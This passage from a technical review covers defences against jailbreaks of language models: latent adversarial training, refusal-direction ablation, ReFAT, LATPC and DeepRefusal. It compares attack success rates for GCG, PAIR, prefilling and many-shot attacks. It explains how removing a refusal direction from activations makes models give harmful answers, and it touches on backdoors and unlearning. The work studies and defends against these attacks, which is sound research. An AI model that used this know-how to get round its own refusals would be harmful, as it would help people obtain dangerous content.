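Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. After some experimenting, Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four layers spread roughly evenly through the network. For the jailbreak experiments, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. PGD optimises all four perturbations together.

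Each layer has its own limit on the length of the perturbation (its L2 norm), so the attack can't concentrate the whole perturbation at one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limits by trying a range of values. Casper and colleagues had already found it hard to interpret a given size or choose one on principle, and later settings differ considerably. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps and a limit of 6.0 on the embeddings and three inner layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps and a limit of 2.0 at four layers, in models trained not to leak information. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because activation sizes differ between models.

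An L2 limit treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that adjusts for this and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar adjustment in one of their unlearning experiments. It weakened the unlearning but did less damage to the model's other abilities.

The perturbation changes only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the prompt is the same for both the harmful answer and the refusal. The attack is optimised on the harmful answer and the model on the refusal, so a perturbation fitted to the tokens of one would not apply to the other.

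**Harmless data.** As in CAT, a further loss keeps the model useful, and the perturbation is switched off when training computes it. For Llama 2, this was ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. For Llama 3, it was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the trained one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_u)\;\|\;f_\theta(\cdot\mid x_u)\big)$$

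The KL penalty is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for a reply to the harmless prompt xᵤ, and it grows as they diverge. It keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, whereas fine-tuning on conversations teaches the model to imitate them, even if its own replies were better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally preserved performance better than this fine-tuning.

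Even with these choices, LAT was hard to set up. Results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbations. When the researchers tried combining LAT with R2D2, training became unstable.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. One was the original, and another had refusal training, which uses the toward and away losses without any perturbation. The other three added R2D2, embedding perturbations, or both embedding and latent perturbations. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They ran fewer versions for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

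They tested the models with six attacks. The simplest sends the harmful request unaltered, and no trained model complied with more than 2.2% of these requests on average. Three others are PAIR, GCG and AutoPrompt, an older method that, like GCG, uses gradients to search for tokens. The fifth is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The last combines a GCG suffix with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers.

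The first five columns of numbers in the table are attack success rates as judged by StrongREJECT, which is based on GPT-4o. MT-Bench scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmless requests imitate the style of the harmful ones.

| Model and training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 17.7% | 27.7% | 8.2% | 16.8% | 20.8% | 46.4% | 0.633 | 97.6% |
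| Llama 2, refusal training | 12.2% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 45.6% | 0.632 | 93.6% |
| Llama 2, R2D2 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 44.1% | 0.569 | 93.8% |
| Llama 2, embedding | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 0.622 | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, embedding and latent | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.586 | 96.2% |
| Llama 3, original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% | 0.839 | 100% |
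| Llama 3, refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% | 0.836 | 100% |
| Llama 3, embedding and latent, untargeted | 9.9% | 37.5% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.836 | 99.9% |
| Llama 3, embedding and latent, targeted | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% | 0.829 | 99.8% |

The combined method was the most robust overall on both models, but most of the improvement on Llama 2 came from the embedding perturbations. Adding the latent perturbations lowered GCG's success rate from 1.9% to 0.7%, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points. PAIR's success rate fell from 3.0% to 2.5%, but this change and the one for prefilling were well within the variation between runs.

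How much latent perturbations help also depends on the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the same experiment with the HarmBench judge, which counts more answers as harmful. With this judge, adding latent perturbations cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. The improvement against GCG therefore appears with both judges, but the improvement against PAIR is clear only with the HarmBench judge. The PAIR result matters more for the argument from abstract features.

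The comparison doesn't show that depth is the reason, either. The combined method perturbs four extra layers, each with its own limit on perturbation size, so the attack used in training can make larger changes in total as well as changes in different places. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't report a model trained with latent perturbations alone, and for Llama 3 they left out the embedding-only version.

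R2D2 tied with the combined method for best against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on, with an attack success rate of 0.7%. It was slightly better than the combined method against AutoPrompt. It did worse against PAIR, prefilling and the many-shot attack, despite needing more than 700 times as many forward and backward passes in training. With the HarmBench judge, it was also slightly worse against GCG (2.8% versus 1.8%).

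The effect on usefulness was modest but uneven. Adding latent perturbations to the training of Llama 2 slightly raised the MMLU score and the share of harmless requests answered, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586. On Llama 3, the combined method lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points, whereas refusal training alone did not lower it. The model still answered almost all the harmless requests.

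Sheshadri and colleagues found the Llama 3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but they succeeded when they presented a harmful request as a question about a history lesson.

### Why the target matters

The appendix to the same paper compares targeted and untargeted LAT on Llama 3. Untargeted training preserved the MMLU score better and matched targeted training against the many-shot attack, but it left the model much more vulnerable to prefilling (37.5% versus 6.8%) and GCG (7.6% versus 0.9%). Refusal training without perturbations protected the model better against both prefilling and GCG than untargeted LAT did.

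A likely reason is that an untargeted attack only has to make a refusal less likely, which it can do by pushing the activations towards nonsense instead of harmful compliance. Training against nonsense may do little to protect a model whose answer has already begun with a few compliant words. The targeted attack uses all of its allowed perturbation to reach states that lead to harmful answers, which are the states an attacker would look for. The comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that knowing the unwanted behaviour helps considerably, even when the prompts that cause it are unknown.

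### Failures with an unknown trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this further on backdoors and on unlearning, which is training a model to lose particular knowledge. They trained five models with planted backdoors using DPO on general examples of harmless and harmful answers, without the triggers. A reward model then scored the replies to prompts that contained the triggers, giving safer replies higher scores. Average scores ranged from −12.7 to −1.3 after plain DPO, and from 0.0 to 2.8 after DPO with targeted LAT. These results were much more consistent than those Casper and colleagues obtained with untargeted perturbations, though the models and measures differed. In the unlearning experiments, LAT made it harder to recover facts about Harry Potter through jailbreaks, and it lowered the score of an existing unlearning method on a test of hazardous biology from 31.9% to 25.0%, the level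 of random guessing. But much of the knowledge could still be recovered. Up to 20 rounds of retraining on the same two examples raised that score to 43.0%. Across the methods tested, such retraining restored an average of 59.9% of the lost performance with LAT and 74.7% without it.

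## Whether jailbreaks work by removing the refusal direction

CAT and LAT both run a PGD search for every training batch. If most jailbreaks had the same effect inside the model, a trainer could measure that effect with a few forward passes, apply it directly and skip the search. The main candidate for this effect is a drop along a single direction in the residual stream.

### The direction and its removal

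The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. At any given layer, the refusal direction is

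$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the residual stream at a token near the end of prompt x, just before the reply begins. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. The dot product r̂·h measures how far an activation h extends along this direction. On average, it is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

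Refusal-direction ablation comes in two versions. Plain removal sets the number to zero:

$$h' = h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Resetting moves it to m, its average on harmless requests:

$$h' = h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r+m\,\hat r$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with an activation h = (3, 4), a refusal direction r̂ = (1, 0) and m = 0.5. The component of h along r̂ is 3. Removing it gives (0, 4), and resetting it to m gives (0.5, 4), so both change only the first coordinate.

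Arditi and colleagues used plain removal. The reset comes from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, who found that harmless requests don't average close to zero along the direction in Llama 3 8B, which makes zero an arbitrary value for the activation. If harmless requests averaged 5 and harmful ones 8, plain removal would move a harmful request from 8 to 0, well past the harmless average and into a range the model may never have encountered. If the averages were −2 and 1, plain removal would move a harmful request only a third of the way to the harmless average, and the model might still refuse. In early small-scale experiments, Yu and colleagues saw performance drop significantly with plain removal. Gemma 2B, one of the models in the earlier study, has a harmless average closer to zero, which may be why Arditi and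 colleagues didn't have this problem.

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each template token after the request. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts and ablated it at every layer and every token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

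These experiments show that the direction can control refusal, but not that jailbreaks make use of it. For that, Arditi and colleagues looked at one GCG-style suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests unaltered, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations lined up strongly with the refusal direction in the unaltered requests and in those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests. The suffix also drew attention away from the request in the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another.)

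Yu and colleagues generalized the claim, arguing that very different kinds of jailbreaks all work by ablating the refusal direction, and that ablation also approximates the worst-case perturbation. They wanted to use ablation as the perturbation in adversarial training, so both claims mattered. They used a cosine test and a restoration test to examine how closely ablation resembles real attacks (the first claim), and a ranking test to examine its strength (the second).

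### The cosine test

Yu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people. They started from 400 HarmBench requests and, for each attack, kept those on which it succeeded. They then averaged the change in activations:

$$s_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h\big(A(x_i)\big)-h(x_i)\Big]$$

Here xᵢ is an original request and A(xᵢ) is the version rewritten by attack A. The test compares this average shift with −r, the refusal direction reversed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. All four attacks scored well above a random baseline at every layer except the earliest. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction falls markedly when a model processes jailbreak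 prompts.

The result is good evidence that successful jailbreaks tend to lower the value along the refusal direction, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, yet the component of such a shift perpendicular to the refusal direction is still 87% as long as the whole shift.

Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. In the two-dimensional example, where −r̂ is (−1, 0), suppose one successful attack prompt shifts the activation by (−4, 3) and another shifts it by (0, −3). The average shift is (−2, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with −r̂. But the first shift has a cosine of 0.8, and the second has a cosine of 0 because it doesn't change the value along the refusal direction. Computing the cosine for each prompt before averaging would reveal the difference.

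Because the averages include only successful attacks, they also can't show whether the shift differs between successful and failed attacks. If failed attacks moved the activations just as far in the same direction, the shift alone couldn't explain why some attacks work. The random baseline doesn't resolve this, because Yu and colleagues computed it by shuffling harmful and harmless prompts into two groups and subtracting the averages. That controls for the choice of direction but not for the effect of rewriting a prompt. Arditi and colleagues controlled for that effect with a random suffix, but only for one attack.

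### The restoration test

In the second experiment, Yu and colleagues ran successful attack prompts through the model again, but fixed the value along the refusal direction at its average for the original harmful requests. This is the reset formula with a harmful average in place of the harmless one. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models.

This is stronger evidence than a cosine because it shows that the attacks depend on the change, but it doesn't show that the change is all they do. Suppose an attack moves an activation from (3, 4) to (0.5, 7). Restoration gives (3, 7), and the model refuses, so the change from 4 to 7 alone is not enough to make it comply. But the test doesn't include (0.5, 4), so it doesn't show whether the drop from 3 to 0.5 alone would have been enough.

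Ablating the refusal direction was often enough to jailbreak these three models. The table gives attack success rates before any additional training, averaged over three judges.

| Model | Ablation | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% |

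Arditi and colleagues' results on Llama 2 don't fit this pattern. They tested the models with their default system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Permanently ablating the direction by editing the weights succeeded on only 4.4% of requests for the 70B model, compared with 36.0% for GCG. For the 7B model, the rates were 22.6% and 34.5%. If GCG worked only by removing this direction, removing it completely should have done at least as well. GCG does run a separate search for every request, which gives it an advantage, and the direction may be a poor fit for prompts that include the system prompt. Without the system prompt, ablation succeeded on 62.9% of requests for the 70B model and 79.9% for the 7B. Even so, GCG's higher success rates with the system prompt suggest that GCG can change something else that affects whether the model complies.

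The restoration result has another possible explanation. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so fixing it at a high value might force a refusal no matter how the attack worked. A check on harmless prompts could rule this out. Yu and colleagues report that scores on MMLU and MT-Bench barely changed, but it isn't clear which intervention they tested, because the text describes restoration while the table labels the same rows as ablation.

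A drop along the refusal direction could also be a late effect of a jailbreak. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, the suffix first drew attention away from the request, and the refusal value may have fallen because less information about the harmful content was getting through. Ablation would reproduce the drop but leave that information in place. Training against ablation would then be easier than training against a real attack, because the model can learn to refuse using information that the attack would have hidden.

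### The ranking test

In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction is close to the worst case. They took harmful requests that each model refused and compared the log-probabilities of a refusal and a compliant answer. They repeated this 100 times per request, each time adding a different unit vector to the residual stream at all layers. One vector was the refusal direction from a particular layer, and the other 99 were random. The refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top in how much they reduced safety.

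(The printed formulas don't match this account. The safety score is a quotient of two logarithms, which rises as the model becomes less safe, and the refusal direction has a plus sign although adding it should encourage refusal. The argument needs a difference of logarithms and a minus sign.)

Yu and colleagues concluded that ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation. Random vectors are too weak an opponent to support that. For a small perturbation δ, the change in a loss ℒ is approximately

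$$\mathcal{L}(h+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(h)\;\approx\;\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\,\cos(g,\delta)$$

where g is the gradient of the loss. Among perturbations of the same size, the one with the highest cosine to the gradient therefore does the most damage. The following estimate is not from the paper. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B's residual stream, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 1/64, or 0.016, with any fixed direction. The best of 99 random vectors is typically about 2.5 times that, or 0.04. To a first approximation, a refusal direction with a cosine just above 0.04 would outrank them all. A step straight along the gradient has a cosine of 1 and would do about 25 times as much damage.

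Adding more random vectors would make the test only slightly harder, since the best of a million would still reach only about 0.08. The useful comparison is with a PGD-optimised perturbation of the same size. Directions from the earlier layers ranked well below the top even against random vectors.

The test also doesn't measure ablation itself, because it adds a vector of length 1, whereas ablation removes whatever value the activation has along the direction. That value could be much larger, and the first-order approximation may fail at that size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* similarly concludes too much when it infers from the falling cosine that ablation can simulate the worst-case impact of a jailbreak, since the cosine is evidence that the two are similar but not that they are equally strong.

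Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, came closer to the missing comparison. They used gradient descent to look for a better refusal direction. The search favored a direction if removing it led to harmful answers but left answers to harmless requests unchanged, and if adding it led to refusals. They compared the result with the ordinary difference-of-means direction on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

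Ablating either direction was about equally successful at getting harmful answers. When the researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, the optimised one did better on average. It also had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the drop in accuracy from ablating it was 40% smaller on average. So for ablation, a difference of means comes close to the best single direction this search could find. But the min-max problem allows a different perturbation for every request, whereas this search was for one direction that works for all of them without affecting harmless requests. It remains unknown how far ablation falls short of a PGD perturbation of the same size.

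### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that a model can have many refusal directions. They searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of directions made by mixing a few perpendicular ones in positive proportions. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

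Perpendicular directions may still belong to the same mechanism, because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one direction lowered the value along another that was perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that barely affected each other at any layer, and found several. Ablating any one of these produced harmful answers clearly more often than ablating a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-of-means direction.

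Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether text can suppress one of the independent directions, by running GCG with an extra term that rewarded suffixes for doing so. The suffixes did suppress it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. This limits what the restoration test can establish. Yu and colleagues showed that existing attacks fail when the main direction keeps its value, but nobody had designed those attacks to succeed without changing it. However, Wollschläger and colleagues' result shows only that a deliberate search can find such suffixes, not that ordinary GCG finds them.

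The measured direction also depends on which requests go into the averages. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal.

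Removing these directions gave less uniform results. On a mixed set of requests that the models had refused, removing any single direction undid at most 14.1% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds undid 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B, 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. The paper also reports that ablating the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the others, which is hard to reconcile with its table entry showing that this undid only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma 2. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, so some of the variation may be noise. Still, the results favour computing the direction from a broad sample of requests. Yu and colleagues computed the direction for their tests from one set of harmful prompts, AdvBench, and one set of harmless ones, Alpaca.

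A possible reason why a single direction works as well as it does is that refusals in training data tend to begin the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", every training example pushes the final activations towards the same first token, and so in much the same direction. Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which for the first tokens of the refusals is

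$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where fₖ is the share of refusals that begin with token k. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. In Labunets's experiments, more varied openings went with activations that were less concentrated in one direction and refusals that were harder to remove by ablation. If this holds for larger models, ablation may be a good imitation of attacks on some chatbots and a poor one on others, depending on the data that taught them to refuse.

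### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Yu and colleagues describe the refusal direction as a measure of how harmful a request looks to the model. On their account, ablating it makes a dangerous request look safe. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, activations grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. The difference of means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 7B, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

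To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers appended to each request a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction could therefore make a model decline a request without making it classify the request as harmful.

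Zhao and colleagues point out that the activations of jailbreak prompts may resemble those of harmless prompts at the end of the template only because the model accepts both. The cosine test used only successful attacks, so some of the alignment it found may reflect that the attacks succeeded, not how they worked.

Zhao and colleagues found that GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive prompts could lower the harmfulness signal itself. Ablating the refusal direction therefore resembles the suffixes and templates more closely than it resembles persuasion. A model that Yu and colleagues train to refuse under ablation could learn to rely on a harmfulness signal that persuasion can also weaken.

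Later work supports the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions but suggests that it varies with depth. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change accompanying a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated most clearly in the late layers. Ablating the refusal direction in the middle of the network may therefore also remove some of the harmfulness signal.

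Chua and colleagues also measured the refusal and harmfulness signals in successful jailbreaks, at layer 27 of the same model. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. PAIR did the opposite. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code, suppressed both. In the DAN and PAIR attacks, both signals were strong again during the first 32 tokens of the reply, too late to stop it. Ablating the refusal direction at every token, as Arditi and colleagues did, would also suppress this returning refusal signal, so in that respect it is a stronger intervention than these jailbreaks.

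The PAIR result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moves activations away from refusal. It also conflicts with the claim in Chua and colleagues' own introduction that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The two teams used different models and prompts. Yu and colleagues measured the change from the original request, whereas Chua and colleagues looked at which signals remained active compared with ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. Both could be right if PAIR lowered the refusal value from, say, 10 to 6 while harmless requests averaged 0. Restoring the value to 10 might then make the model refuse again, even if PAIR had worked mostly by making the request look harmless.

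## Training a model to refuse while the refusal direction is ablated

In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues ablate the refusal direction as a substitute for a worst-case perturbation. They fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests while the direction is missing from its activations, so that it has to recognise those requests by other signs. A later method, LATPC, perturbs only some of the activation's dimensions, and another, DeepRefusal, ablates a fixed direction at random places in the network.

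### The ReFAT algorithm

Training repeats the following steps:

1. At every fourth update, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests through the current model and recompute the refusal direction at each layer.
2. Take a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals, and a batch of harmless requests paired with helpful answers.
3. With probability p, ablate the refusal direction in the activations of the harmful requests.
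4. Update the weights so that the refusals and the helpful answers become more likely.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReFAT}}=-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\,H(x)-R)\big]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x,\,H(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u,\,H(x_u))\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request and y its refusal, while xᵤ and yᵤ are a harmless request and its answer. H(x) stands for the activations at the prompt's last token in all layers, and R for the set of mean differences, one per layer. The paper's formula has no logarithms, although the term for this in its text is "log-likelihood". The last term, which never includes the ablation, keeps the model useful, like the utility loss in R2D2 and CAT.

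ReFAT's perturbation is a difference between two averages, so it can be computed with a few forward passes and without the gradients that PGD needs. The only backward pass is the one that updates the weights. The drawback is that the perturbation is not fitted to the individual request.

Yu and colleagues switch the ablation off when they test or deploy the model. The ablation imitates an attack, so leaving it on would weaken the model on every request. Training also has to include harmful requests without ablation, because the deployed model will mostly run without it. Of the four values of p they tried, 0.5 gave the best balance between safety with and without attacks. They ablated roughly the last three quarters of the layers and trained for one epoch. Longer training made attacks more successful on average.

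### Subtraction and removal

The loss above and the pseudocode in the paper's appendix both subtract the whole mean difference R from the activations. The paper's text instead describes removing the refusal direction, a different operation that would subtract each activation's own component along that direction.

In the earlier example, harmless requests average 5 along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 8, so the mean difference has length 3. The table shows where three harmful requests end up. The rest of the activation stays the same in every case.

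| Value before | After plain removal | After resetting to the harmless average | After subtracting the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Removal and resetting give every request the same value. Subtraction shifts every request's value by the same amount, so the harmful average now equals the harmless average. But the request that started at 10 still looks more harmful than harmless.

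The gap grows when several layers are involved, because the residual stream carries each change forward. Removing a component that is already zero does nothing, but a second subtraction takes off the full mean difference again. If two successive layers had the same mean difference and added nothing, the average for harmful requests would fall from 8 to 5 and then to 2. Over about two dozen layers, code that followed the printed formula literally could push activations far outside their normal range.

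The paper is unclear about which operation Yu and colleagues ran. The formula and the pseudocode both use subtraction. But the researchers also say they left out the reset term during training because it slowed training and brought little improvement. That remark makes sense only if they kept the rest of the ablation formula, which is plain removal. Anyone who reimplements ReFAT from the paper has to choose between subtraction and removal.

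### ReFAT's training data and failures

The training set had 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, from a dataset another team had built for a defence called circuit breakers. Yu and colleagues added 150 borderline requests from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, with answers written by Llama 3 8B. They measured over-refusal on 100 other XSTest requests. Because these closely resemble the training data, the test may understate over-refusal on other kinds of borderline request. In a second check, no ReFAT model refused more than six of the 5,700 MMLU questions.

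Setting p to zero turns ReFAT into ordinary refusal training on the same data, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the ablation. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded on 29.1% of requests after refusal training and 11.5% after ReFAT. For GCG, the rates were 28.3% and 13.3%.

Yu and colleagues also found that, while its refusal direction was ablated, the trained model often began its replies in the same friendly, compliant tone as the original model under ablation. It then declined or explained why the request was harmful, instead of going on to give a harmful answer.

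Some GCG attacks still succeeded. In one of the paper's two examples, the suffix made the model answer in Italian, and in the other the model answered in very casual, slangy English. Yu and colleagues think the cause is the harmless instructions they used to compute the direction, which come from Alpaca and differ greatly in language and style from these replies, so they recommend a more varied set. They didn't test this explanation or report how many of the successful attacks followed this pattern. The model may also have seen too few refusals in other languages and styles during training.

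### LATPC

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, object that ReFAT treats all dimensions of an activation as equally relevant to safety. Their method, LATPC, pairs 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones at each step and computes the difference in activations for every pair. For each dimension, it then measures the mean and the variance of these differences. A mask M keeps the 30% of dimensions with the lowest variance, and training perturbs the activations of harmful requests as follows:

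$$h'=h-\lambda\,(M\odot\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean difference, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension. The factor λ sets the strength of the perturbation and was 0.6 in the experiments. If μ is (2, −1, 3) and the mask keeps the first and third dimensions, LATPC subtracts 0.6 × (2, 0, 3), or (1.2, 0, 1.8). Yi and colleagues warn that a high λ distorts activations throughout the network.

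Low variance is a questionable sign of importance, because a steady difference can still be tiny. The mask would include a dimension in which harmful and harmless requests always differ by 0.01 before one in which they differ by anything from 2 to 4. (A later passage in the paper describes choosing the dimensions with the highest variance, which contradicts the method section.) In a separate experiment, robustness kept improving until the mask included about 80% of the dimensions, so the signal doesn't seem to be confined to a small part of the activation.

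The second half of LATPC addresses over-refusal. Yi and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 3 before and after training. Harmless requests that sound dangerous had started out close to ordinary harmless ones, but training moved them to a region between harmless and harmful. To undo this, LATPC corrects the activations while the deployed model is running. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is of the harmless but dangerous-sounding kind:

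$$P(h)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h+b)$$

If this probability exceeds a threshold P₀ close to zero, the correction makes the smallest shift that brings it down to the threshold:

$$\tilde h=h+\frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0)-(w\cdot h+b)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Yi and colleagues claim that the correction applies only to harmless requests that the model has misjudged. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the classifier is trained on two kinds of harmless request and no harmful ones. A harmful request could also exceed the threshold, and the shift would then have an unpredictable effect.

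The results support this. The table shows results for the adaptive attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. The over-refusal test uses 130 dangerous-sounding requests from the OR-Bench benchmark, which also supplied some of the training data.

| Model | Attack success: original | Trained, no calibration | Trained, calibrated | Over-refusal: original | Trained, no calibration | Trained, calibrated |
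|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.8% | 67.9% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3% | 10.7% | 26.4% | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Calibration reduced over-refusal on all three models, though the rates stayed at least twice as high as before training. Its effect on attacks went in opposite directions. On Mistral, it let more attacks through, which is the price one would expect for fewer refusals. On Llama 3, it blocked most of the attacks that the adversarial training had missed, and Yi and colleagues don't explain why a step meant to prevent refusals would do that. (The paper is inconsistent about the calibrated Llama 3 model. Its main results give an over-refusal rate of 26.2%, and an appendix gives 30.8% for the attack.)

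This makes LATPC's advantage over ReFAT hard to interpret. When Yi and colleagues trained Llama 3 with ReFAT, the adaptive attack succeeded on 88.1% of HarmBench requests, compared with 13.8% for LATPC. But only LATPC was calibrated. Without calibration, its rate was 67.9%, so most of the gap comes from this correction at deployment. On AdvBench, the gap was only two percentage points, with rates of 65% for ReFAT and 63% for calibrated LATPC. Against PAIR, LATPC did better on all four models tested, with the largest difference on Mistral (37.7% for LATPC and 72.3% for ReFAT). Yi and colleagues report the effect of calibration only for the adaptive attack, so it is unclear how much the mask contributes to the PAIR results.

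### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment*, published in September 2025, introduced DeepRefusal. Its starting point is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Once an attacker gets past those, the model often continues with the harmful answer. DeepRefusal therefore ablates the direction during the reply as well as in the prompt, and at random places:

$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r\cdot h_{l,t})\,\hat r$$

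Here l is the layer and t is the token. Q and M are random switches, one for a whole layer and the other for a single token within that layer. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The main experiments set p to 0.5, so training ablates about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. This time, the operation clearly just removes the refusal direction. The loss as printed also applies this ablation to harmless conversations, which ReFAT does not do.

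The method also uses prefix training. Some examples include the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to refuse from there. The training set contained 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 borderline ones. Training took about 45 minutes on one A100.

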